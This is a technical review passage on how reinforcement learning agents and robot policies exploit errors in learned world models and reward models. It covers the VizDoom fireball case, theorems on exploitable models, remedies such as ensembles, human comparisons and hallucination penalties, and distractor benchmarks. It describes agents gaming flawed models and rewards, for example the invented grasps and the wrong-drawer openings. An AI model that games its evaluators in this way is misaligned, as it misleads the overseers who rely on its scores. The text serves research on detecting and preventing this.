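In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of the shooting game Doom. Some of the policies survived almost to the time limit in the model but did no better than random play in the real game. Their paper, *World Models* (a different work from the 2026 survey of the same name), reports each policy's score in both the model and the real game, unlike the Pong experiments with frozen world models.

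### Fireballs that never form

The task, Take Cover, comes from VizDoom, a version of Doom for research. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An agent solves the task if it averages more than 750 steps over 100 games.

Ha and Schmidhuber's agent has an encoder, which compresses each image into a latent state of 64 numbers, and a recurrent network, which predicts the next latent state and whether the player will die. They trained both on 10,000 games of random play. A small controller with 1,088 weights chooses actions from the latent state and the network's memory. They trained it by using an evolutionary search to find the controllers that survived longest in the model, without any practice in the real game.

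In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting at all in some imagined games. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. The real game does not work this way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as the agent exploiting a flaw in the world model to win the modeled version of the game.

The error was in the model's predictions about fireballs and deaths. A faulty value function can't explain the result, because the agent had no critic and its reward was a simple count of steps survived. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that a policy can look good in a model because it reaches situations unlike the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller also received the network's hidden memory as input, which is like letting a player read the game engine's internal variables. This made it easier to find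 movements that steered the predictions.

Their remedy was to make the model more random. The network predicts several possible next states, and the temperature, τ, controls how often the model samples the unlikely ones. A policy that exploits an error in one prediction is less reliable when the model often samples another. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them over 100 real games.

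| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, and the best score on the public leaderboard at the time was 820. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the model, because the extra randomness made the model harder than the game. At 1.30, the model was so hard that the controller learned less. The researchers had to use the real game to find the best temperature, because the controller that scored highest in the model scored lowest in the real game.

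The result at a temperature of 0.10 has a different explanation from the vanishing fireballs. The model almost never samples outcomes in which monsters shoot, whatever the player does, so nearly any policy scores close to perfect. The controller therefore doesn't need to find a trick, and the search has almost nothing to learn from.

### Models that reverse a ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation by how a model ranks policies. Let J(π) be the expected discounted return of a policy π. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that:

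J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

In other words, π is better in reality, but the model gives π′ the higher score. Both returns use the same reward function, so the definition covers errors in the dynamics, not other faults such as false success signals in robot training. A model that doubled every return would be very inaccurate but wouldn't reverse any ranking. A model that gave every policy the same score wouldn't reverse any either, and this is nearly what happened at a temperature of 0.10.

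Suppose a robot is parked on a charging dock and earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays there. It can hold its position with a front brake or a rear brake. The front brake never slips, but the rear brake has a 5% chance per step of letting the robot roll away for good. The robot's world model has these two slip probabilities swapped.

With γ = 0.9, a policy that always uses a reliable brake has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value V of a policy that always uses a slipping brake is given by V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V, so V ≈ 6.90.

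| Policy | Real value | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the front brake | 10 | 6.90 |
| Always use the rear brake | 6.90 | 10 |

The model's prediction for any single step is off by only 5 percentage points, but a robot that plans with it loses 31% of its possible return. With γ = 0.99, the robot loses 83%, because its real return is 16.8 out of a possible 100.

### Why a reversal almost always exists

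The paper proves that such reversals are very hard to rule out. Its first result covers agents that can use any non-stationary policy, meaning a policy whose choices can depend on the time step as well as the situation. For these agents, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or all policies have the same value in the model or in reality.

The proof works by mixing policies. Suppose policies A and B are worth 5 and 4 in reality, but the model values both at 3. The model misses the difference between them but doesn't reverse their order. A third policy, C, is worth 0 both in reality and in the model. If the agent chooses randomly at the start, following A with 90% probability and C with 10%, this mixture is worth 4.5 in reality and 2.7 in the model. The mixture is therefore better than B, but the model ranks it below B.

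Ordinary stationary policies choose actions based only on the current situation. Their values don't change linearly when the agent blends their action probabilities, so the proof needs a different method. It considers small changes to those probabilities. Unless the real value and the model's value rise fastest in the same direction for every choice of probabilities, some small change raises one value and lowers the other. The policies before and after that change are a reversed pair.

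The result still holds if the agent considers only policies that are close to optimal, or only those that are nearly deterministic. It can fail if the agent chooses from a short list of policies. The paper gives an example of three policies that every possible model ranks correctly, but gives no general rule for which lists are safe. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, and an agent that observes the full state.

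### Wrong dynamics and wrong rewards

The definition of model exploitation adapts one for reward hacking, in which two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders while the dynamics stay the same. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking by keeping the real dynamics and adding a bad reward function that produces the same wrong ranking.

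The bad reward for each state and action is the worse policy's discounted number of visits minus the better policy's. In the brake example, the reward is 6.90 for using the rear brake on the dock, 3.10 for using it after rolling away, and −10 for using the front brake on the dock. Under the real dynamics, the rear-brake policy earns about 57 and the front-brake policy earns −100. A robot with this reward and a perfect model of its brakes would make the same mistake as the robot with the faulty model.

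An observer who sees only the robot's choice therefore can't tell whether its model or its reward is wrong. Rescoring the robot's plans with the real dynamics would show which one is at fault.

An error in a reward function can't always be redescribed as an error in the world model. Suppose the designers want a robot to show a green light, but its reward function rewards a red one. The robot can switch to either color at any time, and nothing else affects its reward. The intended and actual reward functions rank "always green" and "always red" in opposite orders. A wrong prediction about what happens next couldn't cause this difference, because the reward depends only on the color the robot chooses. Perfecting the world model would therefore leave some wrong preferences in place.

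### How far ahead an agent can safely plan

A tiny reversal may not matter, so the paper also defines a tolerance, ε. A model is ε-exploitable if reality prefers one policy by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper calculates a safe horizon:

H(ε, δ) = [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

Here δ is the model's largest error in the probability of any outcome, across all situations and actions. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. If this horizon is no longer than H, the model can't be ε-exploitable.

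With ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with an error of at most 1% is safe up to an effective horizon of 11 steps, and one with an error of at most 0.01% is safe up to 101. So planning about ten times as far ahead requires an error bound 100 times smaller. DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of 333 steps, which would require an error of at most about 1 in 110,000. But DreamerV3's rollouts last only 16 steps, so it doesn't rely on its model for that long.

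The brake example reaches the limit exactly, so δ alone can't give a better general guarantee. But most models are less exploitable than the limit allows. The paper gives two faulty models of a three-state environment with γ = 0.9. One has a δ of 0.81, and its largest reversal is 0.66, although the formula allows up to 8.79. The other is more accurate by this measure, with a δ of 0.64, but its largest reversal is 4.35, out of a possible 8.52. Prediction error alone is therefore a poor guide to how badly a model will mislead a particular agent.

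### Whether training finds the error

These theorems show that a reversed pair of policies exists, but not that training will find it or that the agent will end up with the worse policy. The pair might be two policies that the agent would never come close to choosing.

In the three-state example with a δ of 0.81, the model is equally exploitable wherever the agent starts, but whether the agent is harmed depends on its starting policy. The policies differ only in how often they choose the first of two actions, and choosing it more often is always better in reality. According to the model, choosing it more often is better only if the agent already chooses it more than about 30% of the time, and below that level choosing it less often is better. An agent that uses the model to improve its policy in small steps will therefore rise to 100%, the best policy, if it starts at 50%, but fall to 0%,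 the worst, if it starts at 20%.

The VizDoom experiment shows that training can find errors in a learned model. The controller could try unfamiliar behavior for up to 2,100 imagined steps without correction from the real game. The world model had also learned only from random play, so it had seen little of what a skilled player does.

### Shorter rollouts and ensembles

One older remedy is to predict fewer steps ahead with the model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* credits Jiang and colleagues (2015) with showing that planners should use a shorter effective horizon when data are scarce. Agents can also keep a long horizon but stop each imagined rollout early, as DreamerV3 does, though this makes them depend more on the critic.

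Another remedy is to train an ensemble, a group of models that start from different random weights. Where their predictions disagree, there was probably little training data, so the agent can subtract a penalty from the score of any plan that goes there. MOReL, an algorithm from 2020, goes further and treats highly uncertain transitions as dead ends.

But penalties for uncertainty also discourage good plans that are unfamiliar, and an ensemble can miss errors that all its members share. If every model learned from data in which a certain door was always open, they might all confidently predict that it will be open tomorrow.

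### Repairing the model from human comparisons

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes correcting the model directly. A person watches two imagined rollouts and chooses the more realistic one. This is usually easier than demonstrating the right behavior, since most people can spot an object passing through a wall.

People who compare imagined rollouts have to be asked which one is more realistic. Suppose a robot reaches its goal in three steps in one rollout by going through a wall, and in seven steps in another by going around it. Someone asked which robot did better might choose the first, and training on that answer could reinforce the model's error. If asked about realism instead, they should choose the second.

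The training method adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the steps of each rollout, then uses the difference between the two totals to predict how likely the person is to choose each one. For example, if the model assigns the wall-crossing rollout about 7.4 times the probability of the realistic one, the predicted probability that the person chooses the realistic one is only 12%. If the person does choose it, training raises the model's probability for the realistic rollout and lowers it for the other.

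This method needs many comparisons because each one provides little information. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models of small puzzle games from scratch, they needed about a million comparisons to match the accuracy that ordinary training achieved with about 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts with an existing model and collects comparisons for situations where an ensemble's predictions differ.

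With 1,600 comparisons, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%. Choosing situations at random raised it to 93.2%. In Sokoban, 100,000 comparisons from randomly chosen situations made the model slightly worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third. The researchers suggest that random selection can overwrite predictions that were already correct.

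A computer program with access to the true dynamics made all these comparisons, so the results don't show how well the method works with people. The researchers also measured prediction error and uncertainty, but not whether a policy trained in the repaired model did better in the real maze. A model that is 97.2% accurate may still include a gap in a wall that isn't there, and a planner could exploit a single such gap. The safe horizon depends on the model's largest error on any transition. If the model is completely wrong about one transition, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is 1 + ε.

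### Rejecting impossible targets

An agent can also leave its model unchanged and check the model's outputs. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) did this with agents that imagine a future situation and then try to reach it. They used a grid game in which the player has to collect a sword and a shield before fighting a monster. The player can't drop either item.

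Some imagined targets can never occur, such as a grid without a player. Others can occur in the game but can't be reached from the current situation. For example, a player who already has the sword can't return to a situation without it. A filter that checked only whether an image looked realistic would miss these unreachable targets. VizDoom has a similar problem, because a room without fireballs looks normal and the error is in the model's predicted transition to it.

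The researchers added an evaluator that learns to estimate how many steps the agent needs to reach a target from its current state. After each real step, the evaluator moves its old estimate toward 1 plus its estimate from the new state. It sets the new state's estimate to 0 if the agent has reached the target, and to infinity if the game has ended before the agent reached it. Estimates for impossible targets therefore keep rising, and the agent learns to reject those targets.

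The choice of training examples matters because an evaluator trained only on targets that the agent later reached would never learn to recognize an impossible one. Zhao and colleagues took about half their examples from the same game, a quarter from other games and a quarter from targets the agent generated itself.

Skipper was one of several agents tested with the evaluator. About 3% of the situations Skipper imagined could never occur, and about 5% were unreachable. With the evaluator, Skipper chose impossible targets much less often and did better on new grids. Even low error rates can matter for an agent that plans a chain of targets. If each target had an independent 8% chance of being impossible, about 34% of five-target chains would contain at least one impossible target. The share could be higher among the plans the agent chooses, because an impossible shortcut often looks better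 than a real route.

Dyna, an agent that updates its value estimates using single imagined steps, also performed significantly better when it rejected updates that the evaluator marked as impossible. If an imagined next state can't occur, its value has no basis in experience, but without the evaluator, Dyna still uses it to update the value of a real state. A dynamics error can then become a lasting error in what the agent values, because correcting the model later wouldn't immediately correct the value estimate.

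*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* suggests using the same method in MuZero, which could reject an impossible state during its search and generate another. But the experiments used small grids where the researchers could calculate exactly which targets were reachable. The evaluator is also learned and has its own errors, so a planner that searches for high scores might find impossible targets that the evaluator wrongly accepts.

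### When exploitation is mild

Model exploitation isn't always a serious problem. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes a planner that takes five action sequences from a learned policy and improves each one by following the slope of its predicted return. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. In one experiment, Spieler and Behnke added this planner to an early version of Dreamer and found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a two-jointed pendulum task.

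They suggest this was probably because the agent planned only 15 steps ahead and replanned after every action. Replanning limits the effect of the model's errors because each plan starts from a new observation. If the model is wrong about the tenth step, the error matters only if it changes the first action. The VizDoom controller also received new observations in the real game, but it had already learned its responses from long imagined games and could not revise them.

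However, this is one task, and the agent averaged only 147 of a possible 1,000 points on it. A small difference also shows only that the agent didn't overestimate the plans it chose. The agent might still have rejected a better plan because the model underestimated its score.

Results on harder tasks were less reassuring. On Dog Run, where a simulated dog learns to run, TD-MPC2's critic overestimated returns early in training and underestimated them later. Spieler and Behnke also tested BMPC, a related agent whose policy learns by imitating its planner, with an ensemble of five critics. Episodes in which the critics disagreed more had much lower returns. The rank correlation under Dream-MPC was −0.80, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

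Disagreement was a useful warning sign, but penalizing it didn't reliably help. With the penalty added to TD-MPC2's usual planner, the average score fell on all three sets of tasks. On the humanoid-robot tasks, the average fell from 761 to 166, mostly because the score on one reaching task dropped from 5,037 to 399.

Exploitation of model errors is likely to be mild when an agent plans over short periods, starts from real observations, stays close to familiar behavior and keeps correcting its model with new data. It is likely to be worse when a policy trains for a long time inside a fixed model with no limits on what it can try.

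### Does more search make things worse?

Byrnes's fifth prediction is that the part of an agent that proposes plans works against the part that scores them. The VizDoom result fits this prediction if the scoring part includes the world model, since the search found behavior that scored well only because the model was wrong. But Byrnes was writing about errors in a learned value function, and the VizDoom agent didn't have one.

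The strongest evidence that policies exploit model errors would be an experiment in which more search raised predicted returns while real returns fell. Ha and Schmidhuber varied the model's randomness instead of the amount of search. Spieler and Behnke found that more rounds of optimization or longer plans lowered real returns in some environments. They suggest that an inaccurate model may be the cause, especially when plans are longer than those used in training. MuZero's scores also fell in several tasks when it searched much more than usual. But these results don't include predicted returns for each amount of search, so they don't show that inflated predictions caused the decline.

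A comparison of two planners also shows that the amount of search doesn't by itself determine real scores. On TD-MPC2 and BMPC, the usual planner queries the world model at least 9,216 times per action, and Dream-MPC queries it 15 times. The table shows their average real scores on three sets of tasks.

| Agent and planner | DeepMind Control | Meta-World | HumanoidBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, usual planner | 657 | 0.67 | 761 |
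| TD-MPC2, Dream-MPC | 433 | 0.62 | 379 |
| BMPC, usual planner | 711 | 0.58 | 769 |
| BMPC, Dream-MPC | 725 | 0.79 | 874 |

With TD-MPC2's weak policy, the planner that searched more did better on all three sets, but it did worse with BMPC's stronger policy. The planners also search in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the amount of search. But if more search always made the exploitation of model errors worse, TD-MPC2's usual planner shouldn't have had such a large advantage.

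The evidence supports a limited version of prediction 5. Search can find and exploit a model's errors, particularly when nothing from the real environment corrects the model, but more search often helps. A direct test would repeat the VizDoom experiment at a fixed temperature and save the controller at many points during training. The prediction would have much stronger support if the controller's score in the model kept rising while its real score rose and then fell.

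Replanning after every action protects Dream-MPC because each action is small and the next observation arrives almost immediately. It would offer much less protection to a brain-like AGI that could think about a plan for hours before acting, if its first action were hard to undo.

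## Robots trained inside video world models

The VizDoom agent learned its world model but not its reward. A recent method for training robots uses learned models for both. A world model generates video of what the robot's actions would do, and a reward model scores the images for success. The reward model is a reward predictor that takes images instead of latent states.

The policy is usually a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It first learns by imitating human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can improve it further, but practice on a real arm is slow and expensive. *WMPO* (2025) trains the policy in generated video instead. Each imagined rollout starts from a real image, and the reward model scores the whole rollout 1 for success or 0 for failure.

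Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (*WoVR*, 2026) and Chen, Liu and colleagues (*HaWMPO*, 2026) try to make this training robust to hallucinations, generated events that look plausible but wouldn't happen in the real world.

### How an invented grasp becomes a habit

Jiang and colleagues show a case in which the robot grasps an object in the generated video but misses it in reality. Suppose the task is to put a banana on a plate. An invented grasp could affect the policy as follows:

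1. The policy outputs a short sequence of movements that closes the gripper slightly to one side of the banana.
2. The world model generates the next frames. If most grasps in its training data succeeded, it may show the banana in the gripper.
3. These frames become the policy's next input, so the policy moves the arm to the plate. The world model continues from its own frames, and the banana moves with the arm.
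4. The reward model correctly detects a banana on the plate and gives the rollout a reward of 1.
5. The training algorithm makes all the movements in the rollout more likely, including the bad grasp.

The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), runs a group of rollouts from the same starting point and computes each one's advantage without a critic. The advantage is the rollout's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight with four successes, each success has an advantage of 0.94. If the invented grasp is the only success in the group, its advantage is 2.47.

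A false success therefore has the most influence where the policy nearly always fails. False successes may also be most common there, since *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two world models overestimated success, especially for weaker policies. The real arm doesn't move during this training, so there are no real outcomes to correct the error.

### World models that ignore failed actions

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether robot world models can recognize actions that fail. They took successful demonstrations, altered the movements (for example, by opening the gripper too early), and ran the altered versions to see which failed.

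Researchers tested one published model on 484 failed versions of successful attempts at simulated tabletop tasks. The model predicted success, which they defined as a value above 0.5, for 79% of the failures. Its average predicted value was 0.601 for the failures and 0.603 for the successful originals, so its predictions hardly depended on what the robot did. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a similar case in which the generated video showed a failed attempt to lift a milk carton as a clean lift. The paper attributes the error to training data that mostly showed successes.

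Xu and colleagues then trained the model on altered demonstrations with known outcomes. Four separately trained copies wrongly predicted success for an average of 38% of failures. The best copy did so for 30%, but it also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful attempts. A model given the same amount of ordinary training made that second mistake for 31% of successful attempts. They did not show that better predictions led to better robot control.

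World models can also be too pessimistic. In *PrimeSim* (2026), one model underestimated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. Such a model is more likely to underrate good behavior than to reward bad behavior.

### Random and systematic reward errors

Timor and colleagues analyzed the policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy, and found that random reward noise averages out but a systematic bias doesn't. Independent errors that average to zero leave the estimated gradient correct on average. The variance they add shrinks in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of rollouts.

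For a systematic error, let B be the total discounted error that the policy collects on average. The expected squared error of the gradient estimate is then:

(variance from one rollout) / K + ‖∇B‖²

The second term, which doesn't depend on K, measures how B changes as the policy changes. A reward model's bias does harm when it adds more to the total reward of some behaviors than others. A model that added 0.1 to every step of every fixed-length rollout would be biased but harmless, because every behavior would gain the same amount.

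Suppose a centered grasp really succeeds 60% of the time and an off-center grasp never does. If each rollout's score is randomly 0.5 too high or too low, the resulting error in the average is typically about 0.05 after 100 rollouts and 0.005 after 10,000, so the centered grasp clearly scores higher. But if the off-center grasp looks successful in 70% of generated videos, its average score approaches 0.7, and more rollouts make it more certain that the wrong grasp will be chosen.

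These proofs cover REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO, and assume that the policy acts in the real environment. In the invented grasp example, the reward model scores the image correctly, and the error is in the dynamics. But *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* showed that a bad reward function could produce the same wrong ranking of policies as faulty dynamics, so the distinction between random and systematic errors should still matter.

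### How to divide the data

Timor and colleagues also calculated how to split a fixed budget between transitions, which train the dynamics model, and reward labels, which train the reward model. To minimize their bound on the error in a policy's estimated return, the split should satisfy:

transitions / labels = (a/b) × M × (cost per label / cost per transition) × (dynamics error / reward error)

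The exponents a and b describe how quickly dynamics error and reward error fall with more data. M is the bound's multiplier for dynamics error divided by its multiplier for reward error.

In an artificial control task, a was 0.11 and b was 0.96, so ten times as much data reduced the reward error by about 89% but the dynamics error by only about 22%. This is probably because a reward is a single number, while the dynamics model predicts a whole new state.

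In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, the multipliers were 90 and 10, so M is 9. If transitions and labels cost the same and the dynamics error is five times the reward error, the formula gives about five transitions per label.

The formula predicts the direction of a budget shift more reliably than the exact amounts. More expensive labels or a longer planning horizon shift the budget toward transitions. But when the researchers calculated M from worst-case constants, the predicted ratio was typically about 2,000 times too high on one benchmark. When they used directly measured sensitivities, the predicted ratio was typically within 6% in nonlinear test cases, though those measurements may be impractical for large systems.

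The formula also treats all transitions as equally useful, and WoVR's results suggest that they aren't.

### Keeping the world model close to the policy

WoVR starts some imagined rollouts just before the point where the policy usually fails. The world model then generates fewer frames before the difficult part, so fewer errors build up. WoVR also pauses training to run the improved policy in the real environment and retrain the world model on the results.

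Jiang and colleagues tested WoVR on LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks in which a physics simulator stands in for the real world. Starting from one demonstration per task, WoVR raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%. The method from *WMPO* reached 50.9% with the same amount of simulator data, and reinforcement learning directly in the simulator reached 44.6%.

The researchers also varied the world model's training data in two of the four groups of tasks. With 1,500 trajectories from the original policy, the final policy succeeded 75.8% of the time. Adding 1,000 more from the same policy raised this to 77.5%, but adding 1,000 from the improved policy raised it to 82.5%. Starting every rollout from the beginning of the task lowered the success rate from 82.5% to 79.7%.

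*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends WoVR to longer tasks. It trained a robot to pack a phone into a box, which takes four stages and about 700 control steps. When the world model generated the whole task, objects drifted or disappeared, and the model increasingly overestimated success in the later stages. Training each stage equally often from real recorded starting points raised success on the real robot from 30% to 75%. Training on full-length rollouts with the same stage rewards reached 55%. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

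### Reducing the reward for hallucinated video

HaWMPO adds a detector that estimates how far each eight-frame piece of generated video departs from reality. To train it, Chen and colleagues generated video for recorded actions and compared it with the real recordings, combining measures of visual similarity, depth, motion and image quality. Once trained, the detector needs only the generated frames, the actions, the current image and the initial image.

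The detector was tested on 50 video clips, 18 of which people had labeled as hallucinated. Given one hallucinated and one accurate clip, it would score the hallucinated one higher about 94% of the time. Image quality alone would rank such pairs correctly only 31% of the time, worse than chance, so a sharp picture did not indicate accurate physics.

During training, HaWMPO multiplies each reward by 1 − αH, where H is a hallucination score from 0 to 1 and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.3, the setting used for the main results, even the highest hallucination score reduces the reward by only 30%.

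GRPO can cancel the penalty. If the invented grasp is the only success among eight rollouts, reducing its reward from 1 to 0.7 also reduces the group's standard deviation by 30%, so its advantage stays at 2.47. The penalty helps only when the group also contains a more believable success.

The penalty may also miss the invented grasp, because it applies to the piece of video that earns the reward and the grasp may occur several pieces earlier. In the rewarded piece, the banana's movement to the plate could look perfectly consistent.

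The table shows success rates on LIBERO. The version without the correction is Chen and colleagues' reproduction of WoVR, which doesn't retrain the world model.

| Tasks | Imitation only | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Average | 48.7% | 60.9% | 63.7% |

With α = 1, success on the Goal tasks rose to 66.2%. As with the temperature in VizDoom, only tests outside the learned model showed which setting was best.

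Both teams also tested their policies on real robots.

| Robot and tasks | Trials per method | Imitation only | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm: banana, bread, drawer | 90 | 51% | 64% (WMPO) | 80% (WoVR) |
| AgileX arm: towel, cube, tomato | 90 | 16% | 19% (WMPO) | 29% (WoVR) |
| G1 robot: tissue, headphones | 40 | 67.5% | 72.5% (WoVR) | 80% (HaWMPO) |

WoVR's gain on the Franka arm is too large to plausibly be chance. HaWMPO's advantage over WoVR is only 3 successes in 40 trials, which could easily be chance. Jiang and colleagues didn't retrain the world model in their real-robot tests, so those results don't show whether retraining it helps outside simulation.

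### The appearance of success or poor learning

Real success rose in both projects, so the policies did not mainly learn to produce convincing video. Their remaining failures are harder to explain. Before WoVR retrained its world model, success in the generated video could keep rising while success in the simulator lagged behind. This suggests that the policy was partly exploiting the model, but the gap could also arise if the model overestimates success regardless of what the policy does.

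An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by running the same policy from the same starting positions in generated video and in reality. The reward model would score both runs, and a person or sensor would record what really happened.

| Success in generated video | Reward model's score on real video | Real success | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | The policy learned poorly |
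| High | Low | Low | The world model is wrong, and the policy may exploit it |
| High | High | Low | The reward model is wrong, and the policy may exploit it |

The experimenter should repeat these measurements throughout training and compare the policy with one trained on true outcomes. If false successes become more common only in the policy trained on the learned models, that policy is probably exploiting the models.

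*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) gives an example from a learned simulator that doesn't generate video and was trained on data containing no falls. Policies trained in this simulator fell in at most 0.2% of imagined episodes but in all 80 episodes in a physics simulator. A policy trained in another version also fell every time, but that version predicted the falls, so poor learning better explains them.

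In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model without using a learned world model, and measured true outcomes. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training on the reward model's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed because the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own success signal, as a control, raised these figures by 13.9 and 1.6 points. On a real arm, the policies trained on the reward model's scores opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 10% for the control.

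Before training, the reward model gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Training made both successes and wrong-drawer failures more common, so a rising success rate can hide an increase in this type of failure.

This is a failure of outer alignment in Byrnes's terms, because the reward itself favored opening the wrong drawer. To show that an agent has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, an experiment has to keep the reward correct and vary what the agent can mistake for the cause of the reward.

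## Visual distractors in agents that learn from images

Distraction benchmarks keep an agent's reward function correct but fill its camera images with distractors, visible things that don't affect reward. For example, a video might play behind a simulated robot whose reward depends only on how fast it walks. Agents that learn by reconstructing images, such as DreamerV3, often do very badly on these benchmarks.

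Distractors could damage an agent's values by crowding out the intended concept, so that the latent state no longer contains the thing the agent should value. If a large television stands behind the charging dock, for example, the robot's latent state might describe the program in detail and omit the dock. Distractors could also cause false attachment, in which the reward predictor or critic assigns value to the distractors themselves. The latent state might then contain both the dock and the television, but the robot would value a particular program. The benchmarks provide strong evidence of crowding out but almost none about false attachment.

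### Why reconstruction favors the background

DreamerV3's image loss gives small objects little weight even against a plain background, as the disappearing ball in Pong showed. A moving background makes this worse because the latent state has to encode it again at every step, whereas the decoder can learn a fixed background once and reuse it.

Suppose the latent state has room for one more detail. Describing the background slightly better would reduce the squared error by 0.01 at each of 3,000 pixels, for a total of 30. Including a ball would reduce it by 1 at each of 10 pixels, for a total of 10. Training therefore favors the background, even though only the ball affects the reward.

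The reward loss should work against this, because a latent state that omits the ball can't predict the reward. But in Ball in Cup, where the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup, the reward is 0 until the ball lands in the cup. Early in training, the agent almost never gets it in, so a reward predictor that always outputs 0 is nearly perfect, and the reward loss does little to train the model to represent the ball.

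Coherent videos require the agent to remember more. As Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Dreamer's decoder has to reconstruct each image from the current latent state alone. If earlier frames of a video help to predict the current one, the latent state has to carry that information forward, and the dynamics predictor has to predict both the video and the robot.

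More generally, a latent state can support good predictions of future images and still omit distinctions that affect reward or the choice of action, as Kim (2026) points out in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*.

### Benchmarks with moving backgrounds

Most of these experiments use the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks, such as walking or balancing a pole, each with a maximum score of 1,000. In the natural-video version, researchers replace the plain background with real footage, often clips of people driving cars. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) used different clips for training and testing, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorizing the training videos.

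The Distracting Control Suite plays videos behind the robot, changes the color of the robot's body, and shifts the camera's viewpoint during the episode. None of these distractions changes the reward or the physics of the task, although a shifting camera makes it harder to judge where things are.

DreamerV3 averaged 739.6 on 20 Control Suite tasks with the original backgrounds. When Burchi and Timofte tested their own reimplementation with driving videos in the background, it averaged 83.6, compared with 47.9 for random actions. In Ball in Cup, the score fell from 957.1 to 27.9, slightly below the random score of 31.5.

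Images reconstructed from DreamerV3's latent states suggest why, since they reproduced details of the background but often left out the robot's body. Burchi and Timofte call the loss of small but crucial items, such as the ball, "object vanishing".

### What remains in DreamerV3's latent state

A low score doesn't show which information is missing, so in *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) built NoisyShape, an environment where they could check. It shows a circle, triangle, square or pentagon in one of four colors and three sizes. The agent's actions change these attributes in a fixed order. The object's position changes at random and affects nothing else.

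The researchers trained DreamerV3 in four versions of this environment. They then trained small neural networks as probes to read each attribute from the latent state, both right after the model encoded an image and after 15 imagined steps without new images.

| Scene | Shape, at encoding | Shape, after 15 steps | Size, at encoding | Size, after 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position, plain background | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
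| Random position, plain background | 99.9% | 67.6% | 100.0% | 92.5% |
| Random position, random video frames | 69.4% | 29.0% | 98.9% | 87.5% |
| Random position, continuous video | 78.0% | 27.0% | 98.9% | 81.3% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

In the simplest scene, the probes also read color perfectly, so DreamerV3 can represent all three attributes. A random position alone made the imagined shape unreliable, and with either kind of video the probes' accuracy on shape fell almost to chance. They remained much more accurate on color, which they read correctly 93.9% of the time after 15 imagined steps even with continuous video.

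Pixel counts probably explain part of the difference. The smallest circle covers 129 pixels, and a pentagon with the same radius covers about 97. If the model draws one in place of the other, about 30 of the image's 4,096 pixels are wrong, but if it draws the object in the wrong color, all of the object's pixels are wrong. Training on reconstruction therefore penalizes the model more for failing to record color than for failing to record shape.

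Other probes confirmed that irrelevant information was using capacity in the latent state. DreamerV3 recorded the object's random position almost exactly. In a version with 20 possible background frames, a probe identified the current frame from the latent state 82.4% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. When the scene contained a large object and a small one, the probe identified the small object's shape correctly only 40% of the time, even at encoding.

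NoisyShape's rewards are random numbers, so the model couldn't learn from them that shape mattered. The results therefore show what the model learns from reconstruction alone. With an informative reward, it might keep some of the attributes it lost.

Zhang and colleagues also built StarWM, a modified DreamerV3 that selects which parts of the image enter the latent state. It divides the image into an 8-by-8 grid and learns to attend to a few regions. One training signal favors regions that reveal which action the agent just took, and another favors content that stays similar from one frame to the next. A separate part of the network reconstructs everything else, and the model discards it during imagined rollouts.

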